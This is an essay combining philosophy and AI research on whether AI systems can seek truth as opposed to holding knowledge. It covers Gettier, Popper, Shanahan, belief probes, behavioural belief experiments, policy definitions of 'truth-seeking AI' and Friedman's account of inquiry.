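# Whether an AI system can seek truth, and how seeking truth differs from holding knowledge

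## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Truth-seeking is trying to find out what is true. It differs from having knowledge, since a person can know a great deal and no longer be looking into anything. Whether an AI system can seek truth, and not only store or repeat what people have found out, is a question partly for epistemology (the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief) and partly for research on how AI systems behave. The question gained some practical importance in the 2020s, when companies and the United States government began to name "truth-seeking" as a property that AI systems should have.

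Suppose an encyclopedia contains every known fact about a disease, but its entry on causes is blank because nobody has found the cause. A doctor remembers perhaps a tenth of those facts and is trying to find the cause. She notices that the cases cluster around two villages, suspects the water, tests it, finds nothing wrong and turns to the livestock. An editor has to fill the encyclopedia's blank entry and correct any false ones, but the doctor has a question, and what she does next depends on what she has found so far.

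Current language models (AI systems trained first to continue text and then to give good answers and carry out tasks) are hard to place in this picture. They can reproduce much of the encyclopedia. With a search engine attached, they also do things that look much like what the doctor does.

### Belief, knowledge and inquiry

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, which guides what its holder says and does. If the doctor believes the water is safe, she will drink it. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If the doctor has a credence of 0.3 that a virus causes the disease, she thinks a virus is probably not the cause, but she may well think the idea is worth testing. She is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about three in ten of the claims she gives a credence of 0.3 turn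 out to be true.

On the traditional definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would say he knew it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to fix this definition, but knowledge is roughly true belief that is well founded and not true by luck.

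Inquiry is the activity of trying to answer a question whose answer one wants. It takes time and has steps, unlike belief and knowledge, which are states a person can be in while asleep. It is also directed at a question, whereas a belief settles on an answer. Inquiry can fail to produce knowledge, as when a doctor investigates the cause of an illness but dies without finding it. Philosophers disagree about what else inquiry requires.

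### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide its training into pretraining and posttraining. For pretraining, developers start with an untrained network and a collection of text and code, often trillions of words. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might follow, P(next token | all tokens so far). After "To be or not to", a good network puts most of the probability on "be".

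The usual measure of error is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if P is 1 and grows without limit as P falls toward 0. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

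Posttraining turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample prompts with suitable responses, from which it learns the form of a conversation. In preference training, people then rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Often a second model, trained to predict the rankings, replaces the human raters. Developers intend the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the training rewards whatever the raters prefer.

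Since about 2024, developers have added a great deal of training on problems whose answers can be checked. The model makes many attempts at a math problem or programming task, and a program checks each one, for instance by running the code against tests or verifying a formal proof. The algorithm then makes attempts like those that passed more likely, whether or not a person likes the answer. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, on its published rules for model behavior, gives a small example. OpenAI used to instruct its models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but its newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward.

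A trained model only produces output, so using it as an agent requires a loop around it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes such a loop. The model receives a list of available tools, such as a web browser. It writes a message addressed to one of them, the tool runs, and the surrounding software adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. A model given the doctor's question can therefore search, read the results and use them to decide what to search for next, usually without any change to its weights.

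Saying that a language model only predicts the next token does not establish that it cannot seek anything. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. Later training optimizes the model for things other than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped human beings for reproduction, yet people also want to know what causes a disease. Fluent writing about wondering and investigating does not establish that a model seeks truth either, since the model learned from text in which people wonder and investigate. Millière and Buckner also point out that success at a task is at best defeasible evidence of the competence behind it.

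### Four meanings of "truth-seeking AI"

People who call for truth-seeking AI want at least four different things. Some want a system that gives accurate answers. Some want an honest system, which does not assert what it believes is false or mislead anyone about what the evidence supports. Others want political neutrality. A few want a system that conducts inquiry, as the doctor does. Most prominent statements combine several of these without distinguishing them.

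Elon Musk did much to popularize the phrase. In a Fox News interview in April 2023 he announced a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe, and "maximally truth-seeking" later became his usual description of what Grok, the model from his company xAI, should be. Trying to understand the universe is plainly inquiry. His safety argument also depends on inquiry, because he said such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity since humans are an interesting part of the universe, and that makes sense only if the AI is curious. But his complaint about rival systems, a few months before the interview, equated training AI to be "woke" with training it to lie. A rival could answer that complaint by becoming neutral and accurate, without investigating anything.

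The American government took up the term in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking here means being truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, prioritizing "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means not manipulating answers in favor of ideological dogmas.

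The operative text separates truth from neutrality, but the preamble conflates them. It cites three incidents as cases of ideology distorting AI. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a failure of accuracy. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races, which is unequal treatment. In the third, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a strange moral judgment but not an error about history or science. The definition includes the words "scientific inquiry", but the duty of truthfulness covers only responses to users' prompts, so the order does not require a model to investigate anything.

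The purchasing rules that followed have the same limit, since none of the evidence they list would show whether a model investigates a question well. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies to obtain documents such as a summary of the model's training and test results, along with a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for scores on tests of honesty or accuracy, or for the results of paired prompts on political topics. In a footnote, Vought writes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, so he at least treats the two as separable.

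The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) said again in May that agencies must enforce both principles. In August, the privacy organization EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked the government's purchasing agency to remove the "ill-defined" principles from its draft contract terms.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a chapter called "Seek the truth together". It covers accuracy, honesty and neutrality fairly thoroughly. The assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions and generally take no stance on moral ones (genocide and slavery are among the exceptions). It should not lie or change a factual answer to suit the user's stated opinion (sycophancy). The chapter covers inquiry much less, and mostly as something the user does. The assistant acts "solely to support the user's explorations", and OpenAI's *Sharing the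 latest Model Spec* (2025) explains the heading as helping users make their own best decisions. The clarifying questions OpenAI wants the assistant to ask are mainly about what the user means, such as which of two cities called Rochester a user asking about colleges has in mind. The instruction closest to inquiry by the assistant is to look for missing information in files or on the web before asking the user.

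Truthfulness is also only a default in OpenAI's scheme. A business that builds on the model may instruct it to deflect questions about which model it is, or to argue one side of the dispute over affirmative action. OpenAI argues that the change stays transparent because only explicit instructions can override such defaults. That seems to overstate the transparency, since OpenAI concedes in its own affirmative action example that the end user may not know about the instruction. These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, and the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

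Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets a stricter standard of honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written principally by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, describes the character the company wants Claude to have and rules out even white lies. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. It should also be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Askell and Carlsmith include in honesty "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", and they want Claude to treat ethics as an open field of discovery, like unsolved questions in physics. In these two remarks, the constitution comes closer to inquiry than the Model Spec or the executive order does. Both companies present their documents as targets and acknowledge that their models do not always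 meet them.

### Why the other three do not amount to inquiry

Unlike the encyclopedia, the doctor inquires, and asking whether an AI system can seek truth means asking whether it can inquire too. A system could have the other three properties in full without seeking anything.

An encyclopedia without a single false entry is perfectly accurate, because accuracy is a matter of whether answers match the facts. It doesn't depend on how the answers came about or what happens when there is no answer to give.

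Honesty constrains what people assert, given what they believe, but it doesn't require them to find out more. A doctor who has no idea what causes a symptom can honestly say so and make no attempt to learn the cause. Calibration doesn't require much inquiry either. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, even if he never examines the day's conditions. Honesty with oneself is a harder case, since someone who avoids unwelcome evidence is both deceiving herself and inquiring badly. But this kind of honesty concerns how a person treats the evidence and questions she already has, so she could be free of self-deception and still not be curious about anything.

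Neutrality is even further from seeking truth. A program that prints one paragraph for each side of every dispute is neutral, but it does nothing to find out which side is right. Neutrality can even conflict with inquiry, because a successful inquiry ends by favoring an answer. If the doctor finds after all that a factory upstream has poisoned the wells, she can no longer stay neutral between the factory and the villagers on that point.

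Seeking truth also doesn't guarantee having it or telling it, even though the purpose of inquiry is to find an accurate answer. The doctor may be wrong for years while she searches, and a company's scientists can carefully investigate the harm its product does and then lie about what they found.

A language model running a loop of searches differs from the encyclopedia because it issues a query, reads the result and changes course. But it isn't obviously like the doctor, because a user supplied the question and the loop would run the same way on a question nobody cared about. Whether the model has a question in the sense that the doctor does depends on what inquiry requires and on whether such a system believes or knows anything.

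## Holding knowledge: books, instruments and language models

People say that a library contains knowledge, but hardly anyone would say that a library knows anything. Both ways of speaking seem right, so "knowledge" must have at least two senses. It can mean what the books contain or the state of a person who has learned it. A language model clearly has knowledge in the first sense, as a library does, but people dispute whether it also has knowledge in the second sense, as a doctor does.

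### Knowledge without a knower

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1968) thought that what books contain matters more to science than what anyone believes. He distinguished three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, which include theories, problems, arguments and whatever is in journals and libraries. He placed scientific knowledge in the third, as "knowledge without a knower" that doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

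He supported this with two thought experiments in which people lose all their machines and tools, and all memory of how to make and use them. In the first, the libraries survive and people can still learn from them, so civilization may recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries burn too, and recovery takes many millennia. People remember equally little in both cases, so the books must account for the difference.

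Popper thought knowledge could exist even if nobody had ever had it. Suppose a computer prints tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places, a library shelves them, and no one ever looks at most of the figures. He argued that each figure is still objective knowledge because somebody could decipher it. A language model easily meets this condition, since anyone can get facts out of it by asking.

The test is easy to pass, though. Popper wrote that books contain objective knowledge "true or false", and he counted open problems and refuted theories among the contents of thought, so an encyclopedia of discredited medicine would qualify. He left belief out because scientists often work on a conjecture without believing it, to find out where it fails. He described the growth of knowledge as a cycle in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, criticism removes errors, and new problems emerge.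 A library can contain both the theory and the criticism without applying one to the other, so somebody has to do that work. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes a similar objection, that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role of the person who criticizes it. His own thought experiment supports this objection, since the surviving library helps only people who can still learn from it.

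The opposing view, which follows from the traditional definition of knowledge, is that only a believer can know. An encyclopedia contains sentences, and a reader who believes the true ones on good grounds gains knowledge. This view is attractive mainly because a person's knowledge explains what she does. A doctor who knows that a well is poisoned drinks from another one, but a book containing the same information does not act on it. A believer also has to keep her beliefs consistent. An encyclopedia can date a battle to 1415 in one article and to 1416 in another, but a historian who noticed that she believed both dates would have to give one up.

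### Thermometers and databases

Unlike a book, a thermometer has a state that changes with the world. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that philosophers commonly place on an internal state that represents something. The state must carry information, which means that the thing it represents reliably causes it, and the system must use that information in what it does. A thermometer on a wall carries information but does nothing with it. A thermometer wired to a heater meets both conditions, because its reading turns the heat on and off.

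A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which is hard to explain. Flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but a passing bee sometimes causes it too. If the state simply represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. The usual solution is to appeal to function, so that a state represents what evolution, training or a designer selected it to detect. A thermometer in direct sunlight is therefore wrong about the air temperature, because its maker built it to measure that.

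Few people would say a thermostat knows that the room is cold. Its reading affects only one switch. If someone in Norway sees an outdoor thermometer showing 40 degrees Celsius on a January morning, they conclude that it is broken, because the reading conflicts with their other beliefs about January. A database, by contrast, can hold millions of entries and combine them to answer questions nobody foresaw, but it returns false entries the same way it returns true ones, and an outdated entry stays there until somebody changes it.

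A language model has the breadth of a database, but it is connected to the world indirectly, through text that people wrote. Training a model to predict the next token seems to select only for representing text. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training can do more. When developers reward factually accurate answers, they select internal states that contribute to accuracy, which may give those states the function of representing things outside the text. If that is right, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body. Whether it has beliefs would still be a further question, as it is for the frog, which represents flies.

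### Shanahan's comparison with an encyclopedia

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the best-known case against machine belief. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Shanahan denied that the chatbot, strictly speaking, knew the answer, although it is natural to say that both it and Bob did.

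Shanahan began with the "bare-bones" model, the next-token predictor inside the chatbot. Perhaps this model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't knowledge of geography, just as knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowledge about twinkling. He allowed that the model encodes knowledge as an encyclopedia does, including much everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. But he thought that saying the bare model "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda would only be a figure of speech, as it would be if we said the same of Wikipedia.

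Part of Shanahan's argument was that the model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject this step as the mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text, since so much text describes the world. Shanahan had anticipated something like this objection and answered that the mechanisms inside the model, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. That seems too strong, because researchers can investigate, and have investigated, whether a network's internal states differ between true and false sentences.

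Shanahan's better argument is that the bare model has nothing to check its words against, whereas Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the point with Alice. On his view, only something that can update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world can have beliefs about the world. Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that his point was about the word "belief", which is normally used of creatures that find things out and adjust what they do, and not about what language models fundamentally are. In his example, a person can go over and see whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't.

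By Shanahan's own account, the argument weakens for models that search, act and check. He describes a ladder of systems that starts with the bare model and rises through chatbots, models that take in images, and models that fetch web pages or run code, up to robots, with talk of belief needing fewer caveats at each step. A present-day coding agent is well up this ladder. It may write that a function handles empty lists, run the function on an empty list, read the error message and withdraw its claim. This is close to the scene with the pot, except that it happens inside a computer. The comparison with an encyclopedia still fits the file of weights, but not the agent built around them.

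Shanahan had another reason for caution, which still applies when an agent can look things up. He wrote that when Alice checks Wikipedia, she does more than update a model of word sequences, because she shares a world and an evolutionary history with the people she talks to. This is a reason to use the word "belief" carefully, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks beliefs. An agent also usually forgets what it found once the conversation ends, but that doesn't show it lacks beliefs either. A person with severe amnesia believes that the pot is full while she is carrying it, even if she forgets it by tomorrow.

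Researchers on language models are often less careful than Shanahan. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared how their field talks about what models know with the standard definitions in epistemology and found inconsistencies and gaps. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can at least acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains all the cases in which she conforms to it. A child who forms plurals correctly may tacitly know the rule without being able to state it. Tacit knowledge is weaker than Bob's knowledge that Burundi is south of Rwanda, which he can state, doubt and check.

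### Standards for internal representations

Philosophers and economists commonly find out what a person believes by offering her bets. If she would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it doesn't, she thinks rain is more likely than not. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and then uses that mark to produce its text.

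The usual tool is a probe. Researchers feed a model many sentences, record its internal activations (the numbers its units compute), and train a small separate program to tell from these numbers alone whether each sentence is true. The pattern a successful probe finds is not necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four standards for counting a representation as a belief, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

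Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because if beliefs are to explain why a model performs so well, many of them should be true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but decided that this is too hard to test. A representation can therefore meet the accuracy standard without being well founded, so meeting it doesn't establish knowledge.

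Accuracy alone also can't show that a probe detects truth. The test sentences have to be settled facts, for which "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe may have learned any of these. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes had evidently learned something other than truth.

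Coherence requires that a model's beliefs fit together. If a model gives a credence of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should give about 0.1 to the negation, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its credence. The representation should also work for compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak a standard, because the claims in a consistent novel are as coherent as true ones.

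Uniformity requires that the same decoding method works across topics. If one pattern marks truths about the sizes of numbers and an unrelated pattern marks truths about the locations of cities, researchers have not found a general representation of truth. The standard of use requires that the representation guides what the model writes. A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's output, so researchers have to intervene on the representation to test whether the model uses it. In work on grammar that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model became worse at choosing verbs that agreed.

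The clearest case of a network using what it represents is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from games of Othello. Researchers used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the network relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. Even so, it uses the information it represents, whereas a thermometer only displays the temperature.

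When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, nobody had shown that language models represent truth in general in the required way, and they thought it possible that models don't. In that case, they thought, saying that models have beliefs would probably not be very useful. A critic might object that people attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal marker of truth. They look inside models because they think behavior offers too little evidence. If a model's behavior turned out to be informative enough, much of the case for requiring a marker would disappear.

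### Beliefs that predict behavior

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, the system's inner workings don't matter. One objection is that this counts too many things as having beliefs, since we can perfectly predict what a thermostat will do by assuming it believes the room is cold. An interpretationist can answer that assuming the belief must let us predict many different kinds of action, including some in new situations, and do so better than a simpler description would.

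In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into an experiment with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and considers whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

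For every case, each of nine models answered 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating in five categories, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of those 13, 12 stated terms for the decision. Some named a threshold ("screen if the probability is at least 20 percent"), some offered a bet, and some stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder matched the terms so that different kinds of prompt implied the same threshold. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, a bet that wins r points when the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise has a positive expected value when rp > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins 4 points therefore has a threshold of 20 percent.

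They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision, they supposed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief in the disease can only make screening more likely. Given z, the answers are supposed to be independent of one another. If a model had no settled view of the patient and merely reacted to the wording of each prompt, no value of z would fit its answers well.

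Smolin and Wilder tested whether z, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the others. They predicted the decisions from the three probability judgments, and the judgments from the decisions, always on cases they had not used for fitting. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs predicted in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Replacing z with two numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions.

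For the strongest models, the predictions also held for domains and ways of stating the terms that were not used in the fitting. This is the best reply to the worry about thermostats, because a thermostat's one "belief" predicts only its one switch. Weaker models were less consistent across wordings, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, was largely free of these framing effects. For the best models, the stated probability alone also had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. That weakens an objection by Keeling and Street, reported by Millière and Buckner, that a model's stated confidence is an unreliable measure because text generation is partly random.

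Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So part of what one might call the model's belief is specific to a particular conversation, and two copies with identical weights can come to disagree.

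This is strong evidence that capable models behave as if they had beliefs, at least in single decisions about yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence of knowledge, because the concordance score compares the model's answers with each other and not with the patient. A model that was consistently wrong about kidneys could score as well as a good doctor. Smolin and Wilder also grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, for example, will not change her mind because the bets match the probabilities. But the results greatly weaken the case against machine belief that rests on models contradicting themselves from one prompt to the next.

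### Understanding talk of belief

A system might have beliefs without understanding what a belief is. A dog probably believes that its dinner is in the kitchen, but it has no views about beliefs. Two recent lines of research test whether language models understand belief, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about whether the models have beliefs.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but asserting it is absurd because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox in language models, in *Assertion and Belief*. They gave 12 models sentences of this form about 200 facts, spoken by a character called Robin, and asked whether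 what she said made sense.

Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, below ordinary ones and above outright contradictions. Paraphrasing the sentences made little difference, so the models had not simply memorized their wording. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so not asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for models that didn't. It rose far less for ordinary sentences in the same setting.

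Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about the speaker. They had each model rate what Robin might say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she says a given sentence. The two sets of ratings often conflicted. Suppose Robin has seen the evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models judged that she would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet given that sentence, they judged that she might well be in this situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and several models mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning.

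Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working it out from what assertion requires of a speaker. That fits the evidence, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer, and the study left out the largest commercial models. Because the sentences were Robin's, the experiment shows how models interpret another speaker's claim to believe something, but not whether they believe what they themselves assert.

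In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested models on questions about a user's beliefs. If a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", the answer is yes, whether or not X is true. But models were more likely to answer "no" when X was false. This looks like a failure to recognize that people can believe false things.

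Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) offered a better explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They tested 18 ways of expressing a belief on ten models with freely available weights, using 500 true claims and 500 false ones. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false. An inability to tell belief from fact should not depend so much on the verb.

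Nguyen and Salim found that in about 43 percent of a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. When the claim was false, these responses were right only 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check them lowered it to 37 percent. So the models can mostly report a user's false belief when the task is made clear, though they still make some errors. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

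It would also be odd for an encyclopedia to make this mistake. A system that wrongly denies that a user believes a claim, because the claim is false, must be responding to something that differs between true and false claims. That difference may only be in what people usually write, a possibility the failed probes raise, but the system's answers still vary with whether the claim is true.

None of these tests requires a system to find anything out. Smolin and Wilder's models had to judge each patient from the profile they received and could not order a blood test. A hypothetical model might meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for internal states, always bet in line with its stated probabilities, and never confuse what a user believes with what is true. If asked whether a virus causes the disease that the doctor is studying, it might still give a well-judged credence of 0.3 and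 not investigate further.

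## What inquiry adds to knowledge

The doctor tests for a virus, while a model with the same credence might do nothing. It is hard to say what she has that the model may lack, and according to one ancient argument, inquiry is impossible for anyone.

### Meno's paradox

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for the answer. Meno asks how he can look for something he doesn't know at all, and how he would recognize it if he came across it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: people can't look for what they know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. Plato's own solution, which few philosophers now accept, was that the soul learned everything before birth, so learning is really remembering.

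A simpler solution is that inquirers look for answers to questions, and a person can understand a question without knowing its answer. The philosopher Jane Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, gives the example of wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. ("Zetetic" means relating to inquiry.) She doesn't know the answer, but she knows that it is a number and that a careful count would give it. So she knows what to look for and will recognize it when she has it.

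An inquirer needs some knowledge to begin with, though not of the answer. Willard-Kyle (2023), in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, argues that one shouldn't inquire into a question unless one knows that it has a true answer. Whitcomb and Millson (2023) defend a similar rule in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*. Falbo points out in *The Zetetic*, an overview of the field, that such rules explain what is wrong with asking why triangles have eight sides. They may be too strict, since a detective might well ask who killed Smith before she knows that anyone did. A defender of these rules would say that she should first ask whether anyone killed him.

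The solution works less well for Meno's own question. People who ask "What is virtue?" often disagree about what would count as a good answer, so part of their inquiry is working out what they are asking. Friedman limits her account to inquiries with a definite question and allows that some stretches of inquiry may lack one.

### The questioning attitude

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) tells three stories about the fictional detective Inspector Morse. In the first, Morse learns that someone has shot a doctor through her window. He searches the scene, questions witnesses and eventually solves the crime. In the second, Morse shot her himself, and he goes through the same steps so that nobody suspects him. In the third, Morse wrongly believes he is the killer because an enemy has planted false memories and evidence, and again he does what he would normally do.

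All three detectives ask the same people the same questions, but only the innocent Morse who doesn't know who the killer is is inquiring into who did it. The others only appear to be inquiring. Friedman concludes that a person's state of mind makes them an inquirer. She calls such states interrogative attitudes. They include curiosity, wondering and deliberating, and each is directed at a question the person wants answered.

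Inquiry requires wanting the answer. In *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020), Friedman points out that someone can understand the question "What kind of flower is that?" and still not care about the answer, or already know it. But she says inquirers want to know only "loosely speaking", because she doubts that a questioning attitude must be a desire about one's own knowledge. A dog can search for its ball without thinking about what it knows. An AI system might likewise have a questioning attitude without any sophisticated thoughts about itself.

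Having a question is different from trying to answer it. In one of Friedman's examples, she walks along a waterfront, wonders what the "S.S." in boats' names stands for, and keeps walking. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw". She had the question from the walk onward, but investigated it only when she needed the answer. People have far more open questions than they can investigate. Which ones they should pursue depends on how curious they are, how much the answer is worth, how hard it is to get and how likely they are to get it.

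Ordinary actions become experiments once an inquiry is under way. For example, someone whose computer has died plugs it into another outlet to find out whether the first one is faulty. Friedman borrows a comparison from the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who likened mere observation to listening to a story told in pieces, and experiment to cross-examining a witness. Most work on the norms of belief concerns what to conclude from the evidence, and offers much less advice on which questions to ask.

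Questions also have to fit together, much as beliefs do. Whitcomb and Millson imagine a man who wonders who wrote the *Republic* and knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but doesn't wonder who wrote the *Meno*. They think he is irrational, and that seems right.

The Morse stories help with two worries about language models. One is that a model gets its questions from users, but Morse got his from a phone call and was still inquiring. The other is that a model might only imitate an investigation, as the guilty Morse does. Friedman stipulates that the three detectives look alike from the outside, but they look alike only in these circumstances. If nobody were watching, the guilty Morse would go home, and he would be glad to lose evidence that the innocent Morse would go back for. So observers can learn something about whether a system is inquiring by changing its circumstances, even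 if they learn little from a single performance.

Daniel Friedman (2025) argues in *Intentions and Inquiry* that inquiry centrally involves an intention. On this account, the pressure on an inquirer to take the steps her question requires is the ordinary pressure to carry out a plan. The account fits a detective who is no longer curious about a case but still intends to solve it. It may also fit machines better than an account based on curiosity, since it is easier to tell whether a system is following a plan than whether it feels curious.

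### Inquiring into what one already knows

Meno's dilemma also implied that nobody needs to look for what they already know. Jane Friedman largely agrees, holding that one shouldn't have a questioning attitude toward a question while knowing its answer. Someone who says "I know the shop is shut, but I wonder whether it's shut" does seem confused. Friedman also defends a stronger norm, that one shouldn't have such an attitude while believing a complete answer, even if the belief isn't knowledge. Her reason is that having a question open means suspending judgment about it, whereas believing an answer means treating the question as settled.

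Yet people often check things they know. *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality* (Flamini, 2024) discusses the leading cases. In one of Arianna Falbo's cases, a surgeon named Fatima has studied a patient's file all morning and knows that the left kidney has to come out. A few hours before the operation, she asks a colleague to confirm it. In a case by Elise Woodard, a student named Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets x = 15, and later puts 15 into the equation to make sure.

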